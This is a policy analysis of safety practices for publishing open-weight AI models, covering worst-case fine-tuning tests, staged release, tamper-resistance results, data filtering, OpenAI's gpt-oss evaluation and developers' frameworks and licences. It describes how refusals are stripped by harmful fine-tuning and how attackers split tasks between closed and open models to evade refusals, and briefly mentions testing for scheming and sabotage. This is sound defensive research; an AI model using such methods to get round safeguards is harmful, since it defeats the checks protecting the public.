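An illustrative calculation shows how much irreversibility can matter. Suppose a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, and misusers then cause harm at a steady rate. If the developer hosts the model, it notices and fixes the problem in 2 months. If it has released the weights, they stay useful to misusers for 24 months. The expected harm is the chance of the error (*p*), times the harm per month (*h*), times the number of months:

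- Hosted model: *p* × *h* × 2
- Open weights: *p* × *h* × 24

The same testing error therefore causes 12 times as much harm with open weights. To keep the expected harm equal, a company that tolerates a 6% chance of missing the danger in a hosted model could tolerate only a twelfth of that, 0.5%, before publishing weights.

These figures are invented, and other assumptions change the ratio a lot. If better defences halved the monthly harm every six months, the error would cause about 4.5 times as much harm with open weights as with a hosted model. If new tools steadily raised the monthly harm to three times its starting rate by month 24, it would cause about 22 times as much. Being able to fix a hosted model also helps little if a single early attack does most of the damage.

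A developer can make such errors rarer, catch them while it still hosts the model, or limit what the weights can do.

### Testing what others could make of the model

Ordinary tests, which grade a model's answers to requests, show only the minimum that misusers could get from it. Tse and colleagues therefore think developers need to run a worst-case fine-tuning test, like the ones in Meta's 2026 framework and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, before an open release.

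*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues found that the difference between the two results grows with model size. A developer therefore can't assume that a reassuring result for a small model also applies to a larger one in the same series.

Few developers have reported testing their models with harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from such a test before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* has since described a similar test of the company's Inkling models.

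The result also depends on how hard the testers try. There is no standard procedure, and fine-tuning is only one of several ways to change a model. Tse and colleagues suggest considering four groups of possible misusers, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A framework should specify which of these groups its test represents.

Tse and colleagues also recommend new tests whenever the form of release changes, such as when a developer decides to publish the weights of a hosted model.

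### Safety margins and lower thresholds

A safety margin allows for tools and techniques that misusers find after the developer has tested the model. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training and longer reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on a test, and better tools have typically added 10 points to older models' scores within two years. The developer would then set its limit for an open release at 50%.

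Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, but they don't say how much lower. Instead, they ask developers to make an overall judgement based on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope.

This approach could count the same danger twice. If a developer has tested the most dangerous version it could make, the result already reflects how easily others can remove the safeguards. The margin should then cover only what the test missed, such as later tools, a longer period of exposure, and people who are better at modifying the model than the developer's testers.

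Society's ability to cope is the hardest of these factors to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But people everywhere can download published weights, so a developer can't restrict them to well-prepared countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for stronger critical infrastructure and better capacity to respond to new threats, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute. Such improvements could justify a higher threshold only once they are in place.

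### Hosting first and publishing later

In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access to a hosted model, widens access step by step, and publishes the weights last, if at all. This lets the developer learn from real use while it can still correct mistakes. If the hosted stage revealed half of the dangers that the tests had missed, the relative harm of an error in the example would fall from 12 times to 6. The hosted stage would have to reveal 11 of every 12 to offset the difference completely.

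Thinking Machines proposes several kinds of early access. Vetted defenders could look for weaknesses and fix them before the public gets the model, and vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings. The company could also let customers fine-tune the model on the company's own machines. Fine-tuning access is especially informative because it shows what people do when they can change the model. The company can also still revoke it. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using such a service as a rehearsal would usually leave the training data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse, although this also makes the rehearsal riskier.

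Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, report that vetted security partners tested the model first, and that wider access and an API followed. Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a commercial developer can release a model in stages, but Tse and colleagues don't mention any danger found in the early stages.

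A hosted stage can also fail to reveal misuse that would succeed on a private copy, because the developer's filters may block it. A patient attacker can wait for the weights. The delay probably helps more against cyberattacks than biological attacks, because a software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, while a country needs much longer to improve its detection of outbreaks.

Developers that trail the frontier can also learn from other companies' models. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed models as a sign of what people might do with downloaded weights, though a developer that publishes the most capable model in the world doesn't have this evidence.

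Staging a release protects against harm only if the developer is prepared to stop. Thinking Machines says its stages don't automatically end with publication, but it had not yet decided what evidence would justify each step or what would make it pause. It promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should tie each release to concrete, testable safety criteria. Without such criteria, a hosted stage may only delay a release the company has already decided to make.

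### Publishing less than the full model

A developer can also keep its strongest model hosted and publish the weights of a smaller one. A smaller model, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, is cheaper to retrain, so it still needs a worst-case fine-tuning test.

Another option is to split a model between the user's device and the developer's server. Users can't run the full model on their own, so this isn't an open-weight release in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues treat it as a possible intermediate stage, but warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down.

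Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, which a developer could leave out of the public version. A company could eventually sell the full model to vetted customers and publish a safer one. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this technique only at small scale.

### Outside review before release

Outside testers' findings can change a decision to publish weights only if the testing happens before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that every step before release matters more when the release cannot be undone.

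Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons-related and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also reports that where they looked at safeguards instead, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

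Tse and colleagues argue that reviewers of an open-weight model need full access to its weights to test what happens when someone changes them. Thinking Machines says it retrained Inkling itself, so the outside testers may have seen only the version with its safeguards. The company also published the findings itself and doesn't say that the testers could have blocked the release.

The best evidence for outside review comes from research on safeguards built into the weights. Independent testers have often judged these safeguards much less favourably than their inventors did.

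### Can training make safeguards harder to remove?

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make built-in safeguards such as refusals much harder to remove, ideally almost as hard as training the model again. In one approach, developers simulate harmful fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving other processing alone.

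Inventors of these defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps (updates of the weights) in independent tests. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars.

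In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of one Llama 3 model with added defences. The researchers modified each model in nine ways, some harmless customisations and others deliberate attacks, and searched for the most effective settings each time. They counted only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model would be of little use to an attacker.

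Researchers tested 21 models and found an effective attack on every one. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74. The Llama model without added defences reached 0.88, and one of the defended versions reached 0.87. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but few developers would accept the loss of general ability that came with it. Before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on a general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

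Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Some worked against a weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. In the best case, a defence called Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it. Such defences may help when a company customises a model on data that contains some harmful material by accident. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two defences the researchers tuned kept the score below 0.82.

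These tests mostly covered small models, although two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to modify. They also measured harmful answers in general, so a high score doesn't mean a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. But they show that a developer shouldn't rely on refusals to make a dangerous model safe to publish. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to make robust.

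### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, which should take more work than removing the model's refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology texts relevant to weapons. Their filter had two steps:

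1. A program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reviewed the remaining documents and removed those it judged too close to the dangerous topics.

In a stricter version, the team skipped the second step and removed every document the program had flagged. This also removed some harmless biology text, but it was simple and missed less. Even with both steps, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

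The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The team compared them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original test, so the team removed items that other models could answer without reading the question. It also created a second version in which the model couldn't compare the answers.

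On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. It then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as existing defences added after the main training did. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

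Filtering didn't help when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models could use it to answer well. Circuit breaking made this harder, so the team also combined the two defences:

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both together |
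|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Strong resistance | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Gives way much sooner | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Strong resistance | Resists | Fails |

This weakness matters for open weights because people can connect a downloaded model to a search engine or a library of papers. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the information may not gain much from the model. But using a paper also requires knowing which one to look for and how to apply it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of how well a large model without such knowledge could manage complex real-world tasks by looking things up.

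O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much for someone who already has the equipment and skill. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That could stop many individuals, but not necessarily a well-funded group.

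The models in the study were much smaller and less capable than those safety frameworks are mainly meant to cover. Thinking Machines warns that a more capable model may work out the missing facts through general reasoning. Results from other models are mixed. For example, Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss.

Filtering seems to work best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts from a limited set of documents. It has been much less successful at preventing general behaviour such as toxic language. It may also be unsuitable for cyber risks, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Of the risks in Meta's framework, filtering is therefore most promising for chemical and biological weapons.

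A developer has to decide whether to filter the training data before it trains the model. Casper and colleagues note that a faulty filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it could mean starting again. A framework that begins with tests of a partly trained model starts too late to use this safeguard.

### Which choices have evidence behind them?

Testing modified versions of a model has the strongest support. Hossain and colleagues found an effective attack on every model they tried, so testing only the original isn't enough for an open release.

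Filtering has good experimental support for biological knowledge in small models, but its inventors ran the most demanding tests themselves. Tamper-resistant training looked more durable before outsiders tested it. This is a good reason to require outside review, although there is little direct evidence on how often such review changes a release decision.

The case for staged release, safety margins and lower thresholds is sound, but it rests mainly on reasoning. Nobody has shown how many missed dangers a hosted stage would reveal or how large a margin should be. Until there is better evidence, a developer could keep a model hosted and release its weights only if its most dangerous modified version stays below a lower threshold than the one for hosted models. This would sometimes keep a harmless model closed, but the developer could still release the weights later.

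## What do other developers check before they release weights?

OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, but it has published probably the most detailed record of tests before an open release. Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies of them to be as dangerous as it could make them. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and says it puts them through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models. Open weights are more central to the business of other developers, such as Mistral and Thinking Machines, and their published rules are less complete.

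### Why OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add safeguards or revoke access once the weights were out, so it wanted to know in advance what an attacker could turn the model into. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters and fits on one data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

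Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe the test, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They point out that developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the released version, but a determined attacker will use a modified one.

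OpenAI examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in dangerous biology. OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement too, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because the model was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

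### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed the attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, according to OpenAI. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is in the millions, like the imagined attacker's budget. A developer spends far more than this on research, data and failed attempts, so the attacker mainly lacks know-how.

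OpenAI played the attacker with its own reinforcement learning software, the same kind it uses to train its reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results its trainers want. The work had two parts:

- Removing refusals: OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
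- Raising dangerous ability: OpenAI trained one version on specialised biology material with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

OpenAI has kept these versions private.

### What the biology version could do

The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored higher than OpenAI's rough estimate for experts. A developer that tested only the released model would have learned almost nothing about what it knew.

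Results on the other tests were less alarming. The table shows expert scores from the model card and the paper, along with the fine-tuned model's position.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Explain stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that depend on hands-on experience or contacts in the field | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
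| ProtocolQA | Find and fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher expert baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in a procedure that isn't available online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The results fairly consistently showed that the model knew a great deal about biology but was worse than good laboratory scientists at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues had noticed this weakness early and gave the model extra practice at troubleshooting, but it still didn't reach expert level.

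OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had already judged below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking o3. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge and behind it on the other tests in the table. In the model card, o3 leads on tacit knowledge too. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final copy of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

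SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

### What the cyber version could do

Harmful training had much less effect on hacking ability. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

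OpenAI also tested whether models could carry out an attack from start to finish in simulated networks. No model completed one unaided. OpenAI's paper implies that some attempts succeeded when the models were given a rough plan to follow, but its model card reports that none did.

Several factors may explain the small gain. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It also didn't try to open the browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses at long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these general skills, so hacking practice added little.

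Giving the model more attempts helped more, but the gains came slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Hundreds of attempts to break into a live system would probably set off alarms, but someone searching a copy of a program for flaws can keep trying in private for as long as their resources allow.

### How far below "High" was it?

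OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The argument depends heavily on the comparison with o3. If o3 was below the threshold and gpt-oss was no more capable, gpt-oss was below it too.

The conclusion seems well supported for cyberattacks, since OpenAI considered all its models well below High at the time. The margin was smaller for biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the test for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the threshold. In OpenAI's earlier tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations (all except ProtocolQA). OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as High for biology.

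The assessment therefore depended heavily on a test of whether a model can debug laboratory procedures. That may be reasonable, because practical failures are an obstacle for novices. But the result also depends on the baseline. Every model scored between the two expert baselines on the tacit knowledge test, so whether it passed depended on which one OpenAI used, and OpenAI hadn't published that.

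When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it made the decision through a "holistic process". It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. Pre-registering thresholds means setting them before seeing the results, which would prevent the company from changing them to allow a release. OpenAI didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the procedure it followed, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

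### The comparison with other open models

To answer its second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from three Chinese developers. It began with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI found both competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. It concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do with open models in biology but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

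OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm with other models that it had not fine-tuned this way. The other models' worst-case ability was therefore probably higher than their scores suggest, and the added risk from gpt-oss was probably lower than the comparison implies.

Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company couldn't intervene after release. This reasoning is debatable, because being unable to intervene is a reason for more caution, while comparing a model with those already in circulation usually makes its release easier to justify. They acknowledge part of this problem, warning that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical in small steps with no single release standing out. OpenAI also applied its absolute threshold in this case, so the comparison wasn't its only safeguard.

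### What outside reviewers changed

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang commented on the method as outside reviewers. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a rehearsal on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

Some of OpenAI's changes were substantial. It added training on debugging laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench, whose questions a model couldn't have seen before. It switched to a corrected version of ProtocolQA because the old one had overestimated performance. It also separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, which is essential when testing what people can do with the model once the refusals are gone.

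OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- A reviewer wanted every evaluation to use software that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little from doing it everywhere.
- A reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
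- A reviewer proposed a comparison in which an open model answers whatever a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little about real misuse.

The third reply is fair but incomplete. The proposal was about a real tactic, in which an attacker gives the harmless parts of a project to the best closed model and uses an open model only for the parts the closed one refuses. Testing gpt-oss alone doesn't measure what an attacker can do with both models.

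METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had carried out eight and partly addressed a ninth, the request for clear criteria for a High rating.

The review was limited. OpenAI accepted only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days, which probably excluded a study with human participants. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR reports that its conclusions stayed the same, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the published paper differed from an earlier draft. The passage concerned OpenAI's criteria for High, which METR was least satisfied with.

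Even so, the reviewers' advice arrived in time to change the test.

### What the test can and can't rule out

OpenAI's results are good evidence that, in August 2025, a skilled group with a few million dollars would have struggled to make gpt-oss much more capable than o3 with the same kind of training. Few attackers would have had better methods than OpenAI's. The test also showed that the model's refusals offered no lasting protection, so the decision to release depended on the model's limited ability.

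Wallace and colleagues list several reasons an attacker might still do better. Their training data was small and had gaps. For example, the hacking material contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, though other researchers have improved results by having one model delegate work to several others. An attacker could also put more effort into teaching the model new facts, whereas OpenAI mostly trained it to use knowledge it already had.

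That last possibility is hard to judge. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology sources. It found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker in biology than o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by putting the material back, but they list this as untested. The result is weak evidence against filtering in general, since a model can learn a lot from half the material. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed the relevant documents much more thoroughly.

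OpenAI's definition of the attacker also leaves out an important case, which METR notes was therefore outside the review. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that, meaning no harm, retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. Someone with few resources could then download a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI tested.

Nearly all the biology tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work, and none measured whether people with the model got further than people without it. A low score on debugging procedures is reassuring, but the High threshold is about whether the model helps novices, and these tests give only indirect evidence of that.

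### OpenAI's open releases since gpt-oss

OpenAI released another open-weight model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI describes it as a small model that finds and masks personal details in text. A weapons test would make little sense for such a narrow tool, so the gpt-oss test appears to be the only one of its kind that OpenAI has published for an open release.

Repeating the test on a newer general-purpose model could well produce a different result. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, none of its models came near the High level for cyberattacks. In September 2026 it placed its closed model Astra at Critical, the next level up, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. An open model could be much less capable than Astra and still far more capable than o3.

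Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, publishing the weights of a model that reaches High capability would in practice require a safeguard that survives retraining, and gpt-oss had no such safeguard. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and safe releases would need new methods.

### Google's exception for open weights

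The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses open release in a single clause that appears several times. Google sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less extreme risks. Google considers a model that reaches neither level safe enough to deploy, and does not distinguish at that point between hosting the model and publishing its weights.

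If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google sets two conditions for external deployment:

1. The safeguards around its use must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google considers how well they work, how widely it will deploy the model, and what other public models can do.
2. The weights must be protected against theft to a recommended level, or Google must find the protection adequate for another reason. One such reason is that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

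Google could not publish such a model without some exception to the second condition, since nobody can protect a file from theft while offering it for download. But the exception is broad, because Google gives no method for weighing the benefits and doesn't limit the clause to the lower levels. Read literally, the clause would let Google publish a model at a Critical level after deciding that the benefits were greater.

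The first condition still applies and could be a serious obstacle. Suppose a future Gemma model reached the Critical level for biological weapons. Google would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and it couldn't count on monitoring or account bans for private copies. Few models would pass if Google tested the remaining safeguards against people retraining the model, though many more might if it tested them only against people typing requests. Google promises to assess its safeguards with threat modelling and experiments, which would allow either test.

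As written, Meta's April 2026 framework is stricter than Google's, because it requires Meta to fine-tune a frontier model in testing and reduce any high risk to moderate before an open release. Google says it tries to test with suitable software, computing power and "other augmentations", a phrase that could include fine-tuning but doesn't require it.

### Does the framework cover Gemma?

Google requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. For models behind the frontier, it "may" run a lighter check to decide whether they need the full assessment. Gemma models probably fall into this second group because they are usually less capable than the largest Gemini models and much smaller (the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters).

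The Gemma reports show that Google has nevertheless tested the series for dangerous abilities:

- In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google found little knowledge of chemical hazards. It also set the 27-billion-parameter model hacking challenges, on which the model did better than an older open Google model and much worse than the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google again found little relevant knowledge, this time of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It used multiple-choice and other closed-ended questions.
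- In *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google states that the models went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini.

Low knowledge is better evidence for an open release than a high refusal rate, but questions with fixed answers measure knowledge only in a limited way. They don't test whether a model can plan or repair an experiment, or how quickly it would learn from specialised material.

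Using the Gemini evaluations for open models is a sensible minimum, and it avoids holding them to a lower standard. But the same evaluations would not cover the danger from retraining unless Google also tests modified versions.

Google also promises to monitor how people use Gemma 4, although this can't extend to private copies.

The Gemma 3 report states a firmer principle than the framework. Google wrote in the report that it would share models like Gemma 3 only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks", while the framework requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks. The report's statement covers ordinary Gemma releases and the framework's clause covers a model that has reached a danger level, so it is odd that the clause has the weaker wording.

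### xAI, Nvidia and Microsoft

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published weights mainly for models it had already replaced. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Grok-1 was a base model, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to hold a conversation or refuse requests, so anyone worried about misuse had to look at what the model knew.

Publishing old models has advantages, because the company has had months to watch how people misuse the hosted version and better models are usually available by then. But waiting is a safeguard only if the company would hold back an old model that turned out to be dangerous. Age alone also becomes less reassuring as models improve, because a model two generations old may still exceed the danger threshold.

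Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and Microsoft publishes the Phi models. Both have safety frameworks and are among the twelve companies in METR's comparison. Any company that publishes weights, including Google, needs a rule for when any promise to protect them stops applying.

Casper and colleagues knew of no published worst-case fine-tuning test from Nvidia, Microsoft or xAI. Nemotron, Phi and old Grok models may have been too weak to need such a test, but skipping it gets harder to justify with each generation.

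### Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines

According to METR's index, Mistral has yet to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. It has continued to build larger models. In October 2026 it announced Mistral Large 4 but had not released its weights by 17 October, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

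The period between announcing a model and releasing its weights is a good time to publish safety evidence, because outsiders can still object before anyone downloads the model. But if the developer has no safety framework, outsiders have no stated threshold to judge the evidence against.

Reflection, a newer American company, announced its first model, Beam, in the same week. According to Lambert, Reflection and Mistral published their models' scores, and Meta then released the weights of a stronger model before either of them had released its own. He calls the business "cut-throat". A company in that position has a commercial reason to shorten its last round of testing. Because Beam is Reflection's first model, outsiders also have no record of earlier decisions to help them judge how the company handles bad results.

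Thinking Machines has gone further than most developers. It ran its own harmful fine-tuning test of Inkling, gave outside testers early access and has a plan for staged releases. But it judged Inkling against existing open models, so its conclusion depends on what others had already released, as does OpenAI's answer to its second question.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that are better than the best Western one. His leading examples are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August. Z.AI stands out on safety because it released GLM-5.3 in stages and contributed to the recommendations by Tse and colleagues.

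### The main approaches compared

The table covers developers with a distinctive rule, test or gap. The evidence in the last column varies greatly in detail.

| Developer | Framework | Special rule for open weights | Test after harmful fine-tuning | Latest published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | For gpt-oss, the usual High threshold plus a comparison with existing open models | Yes, for biology and cyberattacks | Research paper, model card and METR's review, all from 2025 |
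| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Exception to weight security if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks | Possible under "other augmentations", but not specified | Gemma 4 report, which states that the models had the same safety evaluations as Gemini |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, renamed in October 2026 | Testers must consider attackers who retrain the model | Required for frontier models since April 2026 | Launch post and model card for Muse Spark Open, with a full report promised |
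| Mistral | None, according to METR's index | None, without a framework | None known to Casper and colleagues | Capability scores for Mistral Large 4, announced before the weights |
| Thinking Machines | Staged-release plan, with a fuller framework promised | Wider access in stages, which need not end in publication | Yes, for Inkling | Company account of its own test and of four outside reviews |
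| Z.AI | Recommendations written with Concordia AI | Lower capability thresholds than for hosted models | Recommended | Account of the staged release of GLM-5.3 |

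## Can licences and add-on filters make deployers responsible for safety?

Developers that publish weights expect deployers, the companies and people who run a downloaded model or build products on it, to do part of the safety work. The developer tests the model and documents its weaknesses, and the deployer is supposed to add filters, test its own product and follow the terms of use. Licences make some of these expectations legal duties, and free filters make them cheaper to meet, but both mainly influence companies that already have a reason to behave well.

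### What Meta leaves to the deployer

Meta describes this division of labour most fully in the model card for its small open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. Meta reports its own tests of harmful content, privacy, agent behaviour and dangerous capabilities, then strongly recommends that people deploy Glimmer only as part of a larger system with additional guardrails. It says developers should run their own safety tests for their application and languages and, if the model can take real-world actions, consider asking a person to confirm the irreversible ones. If people under 18 may use the product, Meta makes the deployer responsible for assessing and reducing the risks.

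Much of this is sensible, because a homework helper and a code review tool need different filters, and Meta can't know which one somebody will build.

But the deployer may start with less protection than the card suggests. Meta writes that it tested systems in which filters screened Glimmer's prompts and answers, but the release files it lists don't include a filter. The model's Hugging Face page also offers a ready-made command for connecting Glimmer to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and the command has the "accept-risk" option switched on.

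### Three sets of terms

Meta has released its open models under quite different licences:

| | Llama models | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's community licence, with an acceptable use policy | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | Muse Model License |
| Banned uses | A long list, including terrorism, child exploitation, military uses and running critical infrastructure | None | None described in Meta's launch post |
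| Duties when sharing the model | Pass on the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Pass on the licence, keep legal notices and mark changed files | None described in the launch post |
| Termination | Meta can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Users lose patent rights if they sue over patents in the model | Not described in the launch post |
| Commercial limits | The largest companies, by number of users, need separate permission | None | Larger hosting companies need a separate agreement |

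The Llama terms come closest to making deployers responsible for safety. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use the model only if they obey the law and the acceptable use policy. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who accesses or uses the model, even if they have signed nothing. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users also promise not to "allow others to use" the model for the harms it lists.

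That last promise matters most for a company with customers. If a company runs a Llama chatbot and ignores repeated complaints that a customer is using it to write threats, it is arguably allowing the misuse. But Meta doesn't specify how closely a company must monitor its customers or whether it must run a filter, so a careless company could argue that it didn't know about the misuse.

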